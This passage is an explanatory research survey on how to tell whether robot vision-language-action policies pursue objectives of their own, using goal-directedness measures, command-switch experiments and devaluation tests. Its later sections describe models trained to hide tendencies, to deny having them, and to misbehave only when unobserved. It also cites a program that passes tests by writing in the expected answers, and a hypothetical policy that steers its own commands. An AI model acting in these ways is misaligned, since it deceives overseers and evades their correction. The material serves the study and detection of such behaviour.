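The move to the planner still has some value for safety. The planner's commands are short texts, so people or other software can record them and block a command before the robot moves. Developers can also replace a planner that behaves badly without retraining the policy. Both advantages depend on keeping the planner and the policy separate. In π0.5 and in the thinking mode of Gemini Robotics 1.5, the same network writes the steps and carries them out. Google DeepMind reports that people can inspect the VLA's written thoughts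 and predict what it will do next, but its evidence is qualitative. The LIBERO experiments are a reason for caution, since a written plan to fetch the milk is a useful safeguard only if the arm follows it.

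## Tests for an objective held by the policy itself

A robot that keeps picking up a cup might have an objective of its own. It might also be following instructions from a planner that keeps sending it to pick up cups, or repeating a reaching motion it learned in the same kitchen. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a measure of how well a goal explains behaviour, and situations in which the three explanations predict different behaviour.

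### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

For Dennett, a system has a goal to the extent that the goal helps to predict what the system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG. An observer first proposes a goal, written as a utility function $U$ that scores outcomes. The observer then constructs a family of model policies that pursue the goal with every possible degree of success and are otherwise as random as possible, so that they assume nothing beyond the goal. MEG measures how much better the best of these models predicts the real policy's decisions than blind guessing does:

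$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D \Big(\log \pi'(D \mid x_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the real policy, $\Pi_U$ the family of models, $D$ a decision, $x_D$ the information available for that decision, and $n_D$ the number of options. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a cup and a bowl stand on a table, the planner names each half the time, and the arm always takes one of them. Guessing gives each object a probability of ½. If the policy is perfectly obedient, the goal "take the named object" predicts every choice with certainty and scores $0 - \ln ½ = \ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, the highest possible. The goal "take the cup" scores 0 for the same policy. Its model policies take the cup equally often under either command, and the obedient policy takes the cup half the time, so the best of them also gives each object a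 probability of ½.

| Invented policy | Score for "take the named object" | Score for "take the cup" |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the named object | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always takes the cup | 0 | 0.69 |
| Takes the cup 87% of the time, whatever the command | 0 | 0.31 |
| Takes the cup 97% of the time when told to, and 87% when told to take the bowl | 0.005 | 0.41 |
| Always takes the object on the left, when the objects swap sides at random | 0 | 0 |

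In the third row, the best model also takes the cup 87 per cent of the time. The average logarithm of its predictions is $0.87 \ln 0.87 + 0.13 \ln 0.13 = -0.386$, which is 0.307 better than guessing. In the fourth row, a weak response to the command contributes little.

If the cup had stood on the left in every trial, the policy in the last row would have scored 0.69 for "take the cup" without any tendency to seek cups. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a score describes behaviour only in the situations tested and can change when those situations do. A single high score therefore can't distinguish an objective from a habit tied to the scene's layout. Pooling trials from many scenes, with the objects in varied places, should lower the score for "take the cup" if the policy has only the habit, and leave it high if the policy has the objective.

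Oddly, a policy that always takes the object the planner did *not* name also scores 0.69 for "take the named object" under this definition, because the family includes models that act against the goal. Giving a negative score to policies that do worse than chance would fix this.

When the observer has no particular goal in mind, they can choose some variables and search for the utility function over them that gives the highest score. That score depends heavily on which variables they choose. If the only variable is which object the arm takes, the obedient policy scores 0, because no constant preference for cups or bowls predicts its choices. If the command is also a variable, the obedient policy scores 0.69, but so does the policy that always takes the cup, so the observer has to check which utility function produced the score. If the variables include the policy's own movements, every deterministic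 policy gets the highest score, because some utility function rewards exactly the movements it makes.

One theorem in the same work concerns long-term goals. If a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's state must be at least as high as its score for next week's. An observer could therefore detect a policy's preparation for a later goal in earlier states, provided they measured the relevant variables, such as battery charge.

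MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure only in a small grid world, where a simulated agent had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, optimal agents scored lower on the measure, because an agent could more easily succeed by luck. For the same reason, a robot test in which almost any grasp ends with the cup in the gripper would reveal little. Researchers also have to run other policies in the same environment to calculate the score exactly. For robots, this mostly means simulation, and the computation may be intractable for an environment as complex as a kitchen.

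### Allowing for a lack of skill

A clumsy robot may score low for a goal that it pursues as well as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a system's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

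$R_\pi$ is the system's result on the task, $R_{\text{random}}$ the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ the result it would get by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the system did as well as its abilities allow, even if it failed the task.

The team estimated each model's abilities from subtasks. In one experiment, language models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different readings each time. The team separately tested how accurately each model could measure a block when that was its only job, then simulated the towers it would have built with the same accuracy. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, and most built worse towers than they could have. In these tests, run in March and April 2025, even the two best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet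 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, seemed to fall somewhat short on the tasks that involved measuring. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

π0.5 succeeded at 98.2 per cent of LIBERO-Object tasks with the normal command, but when Jiang and colleagues named another object in the scene, it completed the task with that object in only 11.5 per cent of trials. If it could handle the other objects as reliably as the usual one, and random movements never succeeded, the formula would give it a rough score of 0.115 / 0.982, or about 0.12, for the new command. The low score would then reflect something other than clumsiness, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was a habit or an objective. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measure only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt, not any goals that come from training.

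### Comparing actions with the network's own map

A system may fail because it represents its surroundings incorrectly. To allow for this, an observer has to know how the system represents them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine behavioural tests with probes for this purpose in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, a text map of a maze and had it move to a goal square one step at a time.

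The researchers first tested the model's behaviour. Rotating or mirroring the maze made no significant difference to its performance, so it wasn't relying on a particular layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every trial. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of trials, and 75 per cent of its moves off the best route were toward the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key 67.3 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, training gave it a tendency that competes with the goal in the prompt. Tests for a persistent objective are meant to detect such tendencies, but a weak pull toward keys is much less than a stable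 aim.

The team then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. The best probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct in the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves given the model's inaccurate representation of the maze.

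The same comparison could help explain why a robot arm closes on the place where the salad dressing used to be. If the network's activations represent the bottle in its old place, the arm may be pursuing the bottle with a mistaken belief about its location. If they represent the bottle in its new place and the arm still goes to the old one, habit is the better explanation. The evidence would still be indirect, because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activations to change the represented position of the model or the goal, the model's choice of action changed only if they intervened in all layers at once and at particular points in the text. So they haven't yet shown that the maps they decoded guide the model's moves.

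### Whether such measurements can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such method measures an objective property, partly because any behaviour fits many goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be seeking that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Adding a condition to a goal's description always produces another goal, and no general method identifies the right level of detail. A robot arm that takes the cup could equally be seeking red things, things with handles, or whatever is nearest the sink.

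They also object that the mathematics behind MEG assumes the agent is the only decision-maker. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. A policy and a planner that react to each other pose a similar problem.

They argue that looking inside the network doesn't help, because different networks can pursue the same goal through different computations, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be aware only of searching for something yellow when it is searching for cheese. They are criticising a proposal by Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, to train a classifier to recognise goal-directed systems. In small decision problems, the classifier learned to separate policies that were optimal for some reward from random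 ones. For language models, Xu and Rivera instead compared models trained on one word fragment in each text with models trained on all of them, and a classifier could tell the two apart from their activations. This difference in training is a weak proxy for having a goal. Applied to a VLA, such a classifier might reveal how developers had trained the network without revealing what the network pursues.

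To show that such searches can fail completely, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained a classifier to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well an observer's model fits a system, rather than describing the system alone.

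The best reply is that the measures are relative but not arbitrary. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says that a formal measure makes the interpretation "explicit and relative to candidate objectives". Speed also depends on the choice of a frame of reference, but it has a definite value once the frame is chosen. Similarly, once the observer has stated the candidate goal, the variables and the trials, MEG has the same value whoever calculates it.

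Fine distinctions between goals matter only when they lead to different behaviour, which an experimenter can test. For example, an experimenter could paint the red cup blue and put a red bowl beside it to see whether the arm prefers cups or red things. No finite series of trials can rule out every alternative, but someone who needs to know whether the arm will leave the cup alone when told to doesn't have to determine whether its goal is the cup or the handle.

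The experiment with 1,000 networks is also good evidence against only one method, which is using a classifier on raw weights to tell what a network has learned. The networks had learned different tasks, and the classifier failed to find that difference in their weights. Running each network on examples from both tasks should show which one it had learned.

Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the measures may be useful in practice, and they recommend watching systems in realistic simulations. But their criticism means that a policy may have a goal even if it scores low for every goal tested, and MacDermott and colleagues agree.

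### Seven tests and what they would show

A robot's success rate can't distinguish between the explanations, because different policies can earn the same score. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems by their behaviour, gives the example of two programs that each get a piece of software to pass its tests, one by fixing the underlying fault and the other by writing in the expected answers. Something similar may have happened when Yardımcı (2026), in *Heed*, replaced the vision-language model inside GR00T N1.7 with a fuller version. The two versions succeeded in 332 and 335 of 400 trials, but in 77 trials one succeeded where the other failed. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the policy starts each movement from random noise.

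More informative tests change one condition at a time and record where the arm goes. The table covers a case in which the suspected objective is to have the cup, the cup is also the usual target in the training scene, and the planner's instruction may specify either the cup or the bowl.

| Change | An instruction follower | A scene habit | A persistent objective | Tested on robots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
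| Remove the command | Has no definite target | Makes the usual movement for the scene | Goes for the cup, even in new scenes | Yes |
| Switch the command midway | Turns to the new object | Continues as the scene and the arm's position suggest | Goes for the cup, whichever command came first | Yes |
| Contradict the objective ("take the bowl, leave the cup") | Takes the bowl | Makes the usual movement | Takes the cup, wherever it stands | Yes |
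| Block the usual route | Looks for another way to the named object | Repeats the movement or stalls | Looks for another way to the cup, whatever the command | Only for outcomes that the command asked for |
| Make having the cup worthless, with the same command | Still obeys | Still makes the usual movement | Stops seeking the cup | Apparently not |
| Replace the planner | Obeys the new planner | Makes the same movement in the same scene | Seeks the cup under both planners | Partly |
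| Let the arm's behaviour affect the next command | Makes no use of this | Makes no use of this | Favours behaviour that leads to commands for the cup | Apparently not |

No single row is decisive, because a policy that follows instructions well may fail at a blocked route only because it can't push a box aside, and in a familiar scene the arm would go to the cup whether the policy had a habit or an objective. The experiments in which the arm kept taking the ketchup cover the rows on removed and contradicted commands, and they favour habit because the preferred object changed from scene to scene. Google DeepMind's comparison of two planners covers part of the sixth row, but it measured success at the assigned task rather than whether some other outcome persisted under both planners.

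### Switching the command midway

Switching the command partway through a task has become the best-studied of these tests since the summer of 2026, and at first sight its results look like evidence of persistent goals. Yardımcı started GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 on one LIBERO task, then replaced the command with another that was feasible in the same scene. The switch came at 40 or 70 per cent of the first task's usual duration. Each policy attempted 2,160 episodes across 12 pairs of tasks.

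| Result | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the new task | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| Completed only the old task | 61.4% | 29.2% |
| Completed neither | 34.1% | 70.0% |

In nearly half of the episodes in which GR00T N1.7 completed the new task, it finished the old one first. Yet it solved more than 80 per cent of the tasks when the command stayed the same from the start. When the command changed at 10 per cent of the usual time, GR00T N1.7 did only the new task in about a third of the episodes, but when the change came at 25 per cent or later, it did so in fewer than one in 20. In a small trial, a simulated humanoid whose command changed from closing the fridge door to opening a cabinet still closed the fridge in eight of ten episodes and did neither task in the other two.

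Across the 12 pairs, the arm carried on with whatever task it had started after the command changed, so a preference for one particular outcome doesn't explain the results. In the basic design, the policy's input no longer includes the old command after the switch, so only the scene and the arm's position can keep the old task going. The policy's persistence therefore has a different source from that of a person who finished closing the fridge after being told to open a cabinet, who would seem committed to closing the fridge.

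*DeRail* (2026) supports this explanation with tests of five policies, some of which keep a record of recent moments. Each time the command switched, the researchers deleted that record and any movements left over from the old command. Later switches still generally led to worse performance. The researchers also trained a policy on the command "remain still" and gave it that command partway through a task. When the gripper was already close to an object, the policy often went on to grasp it. After other switches, the arm sometimes drifted toward a task that neither command had mentioned, because it was near the path demonstrators had taken for that task. A habit triggered by the scene and the arm's position would produce this drift, but an objective left over from the first command would not.

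The two studies differ considerably in how often the switch failed. In *DeRail*, π0.5 completed the new LIBERO task 90.0 per cent of the time when the switch came after ten steps, and 34.4 per cent when it came after 25. Yardımcı's success rate was 0.8 per cent, and differences in model version, task pairs and switch times may account for much of the gap. On a second benchmark, *DeRail* found success rates close to Yardımcı's, with π0.5 at 5.8 per cent for switches after 15 to 21 steps. The team then computed the movements for the new command and for each task that seemed to be interfering, and exaggerated the difference between them. Success rose to 54.6 per cent, so the new command was still affecting the policy's output, but too weakly.

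A pass-or-fail score hides such weak effects. *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) compares how far the policy's average movement shifts when the command changes with the shift needed to begin the new task. If the old task takes the gripper 10 centimetres to the left and the new one 10 centimetres to the right, the required shift is 20 centimetres. A policy whose movement shifts by 2 centimetres has made a tenth of the change. According to Yardımcı, the same study raised π0.5's success after late switches from about 1 per cent to between 85 and 92 per cent by training it on examples of switching. A tendency that disappears with suitable examples could still have been an objective, since training can remove objectives too, but these results do not require that explanation.

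The test is harder to interpret when a policy has access to its earlier commands. *SwitchVLA* (2025) describes a policy that receives both the previous and current commands and uses them to decide whether to continue, undo its last movements or advance to the new task. If such a policy kept working on the old task, the stored command might be the cause, so researchers would have to delete it before attributing the persistence to the weights.

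### Tests that remain to be run

A persistent objective would be most visible if researchers combined two of the changes. They could ask for the bowl in an unfamiliar room, with the cup behind a box. An arm that pushed the box aside and took the cup would be pursuing something nobody had asked for, using a method it hadn't learned from the scene. Existing policies do sometimes try another way after a failure, but always to carry out the command. The maze experiments with a locked door have the same limitation, and they involve a language model rather than a robot.

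Devaluation is harder to arrange. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two ways to do it with an artificial agent. The experimenter can tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless, or can set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent. Only the second method avoids giving a robot policy a new cue. Suppose a policy has learned to fetch the cup through reinforcement learning. The researchers could start every episode of the separate phase with the cup already in the gripper and reward the policy for letting go, so that this phase never trains the reach. They would then put the cup back on the table and record the first few reaches, with no further training. If the arm now reached for the cup less often, the reach must have depended on the value of holding the cup. Any extra training might also make the arm reach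 less in general, so a second group of policies would need the same training with the bowl instead.

A policy could fail the devaluation test and still have a dangerous tendency. The robot that looks up its moves to the charger in a fixed table would keep going there after the charger had become worthless, because the table doesn't record why the moves were good. It would also get back to the charger from any cell. Devaluation can show that a policy chooses movements for their outcomes, but a policy that doesn't choose them that way may still reach the same outcome from many starting points.

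Testing whether a policy tries to influence its commands would require a planner whose next command depends on what the arm does. For example, the robot could be allowed to put a finished item on either of two trays, both of which satisfy the current command. If it uses the left tray, the next command is an easy one about cups, and if it uses the right, the next command is to fold trousers. A policy that only carries out commands has no reason to prefer either tray. One that favoured cups or a high success rate would come to use the left tray, provided its training or memory had let it discover the rule. Reversing the rule would then show whether the policy was seeking the easier commands or had only developed a habit of using the left tray.

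Yardımcı proposes a training method that comes close to rewarding a policy for influencing its own instructions. The method rewards the robot each time it fulfils the current instruction, and one episode can include several instructions. The experimenter sets the time of each switch in advance, so the policy gains nothing by trying to affect the next command. That would change if a live planner reacted to the robot.

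### Planting an objective to check the tests

If researchers ran all seven tests on a VLA and found no persistent objective, the VLA might have none, or the tests might be too weak to detect one. Researchers in other sciences address this problem with a *positive control*, a sample known to contain what they are looking for. Here the control would be a policy deliberately trained to hold a hidden objective.

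In 2025, researchers began giving language models hidden tendencies to test whether an investigator could find them, but they used only a handful of models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and was further trained not to admit to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its tendency. When it used only ordinary conversation, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best tool, which generated many varied texts for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that examine the network's activations did less well, and one of them lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

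These figures show how little a clean result can mean. Take an invented case in which one policy in ten has a hidden objective, and a test finds it with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that an objective is there after all is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-d)}{0.1\,(1-d) + 0.9}$$

Without a positive control, we don't know $d$, the share of hidden objectives that the test finds. If $d$ is 0.355, a negative result lowers the chance of a hidden objective only from 10 to 6.7 per cent. The chance falls to 4.5 per cent if $d$ is 0.58, and to about 0.6 per cent if $d$ is 0.95.

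How the researchers planted a tendency also affected how easily the investigator found it. Models that had learned it from documents describing their behaviour were easier to expose than models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour, and some tools that helped with the first kind of model hurt performance on the second. VLAs learn mainly from examples. A control experiment on robots would need objectives planted in several ways, because a test that finds one kind might miss another.

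Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, report a case in which behavioural tests failed to detect a hidden tendency. They trained five models to misbehave only when the prompt suggested that nobody would review the answer, and five matching models that never misbehaved. One of the first five, for example, stopped warning users of obvious dangers. Ten standard attempts to bring out the misbehaviour produced it equally often in both groups. The researchers then trained all the models on open examples of the misbehaviour, but allowed only 5 per cent of the parameters to change. The models that already had the hidden tendency could be identified because they learned the misbehaviour faster.

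For a robot, the equivalent would be to give a VLA a few demonstrations of keeping the cup and measure how quickly it learned to do so, compared with a VLA known to have no such objective. The auditor wouldn't need to know which scene triggers the behaviour, but would still have to guess the objective to choose the demonstrations. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit, and they tested only seven of the AuditBench models, chosen for how clearly each showed its hidden behaviour. A positive control also needs checking, because if training failed to plant the objective, a negative result doesn't show that the test missed it.

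A robot version of this experiment could use three groups of copies of the same VLA. The first would be trained to keep the cup out of the sink, in many rooms and by many means, while otherwise obeying commands. The second would be trained to make a single movement that happens to keep the cup out of the sink in one kitchen. The third would get the same amount of extra training on ordinary tasks. Testers who didn't know which policy was which would then run the seven tests. Good tests should show an objective in the first group, a habit in the second, and no objective in the third. The language models don't provide a comparison between objectives and habits, because many of their hidden tendencies, such as flattery, may be habits. No one appears to have published such an experiment with robots, so the sensitivity of the seven tests is unknown.
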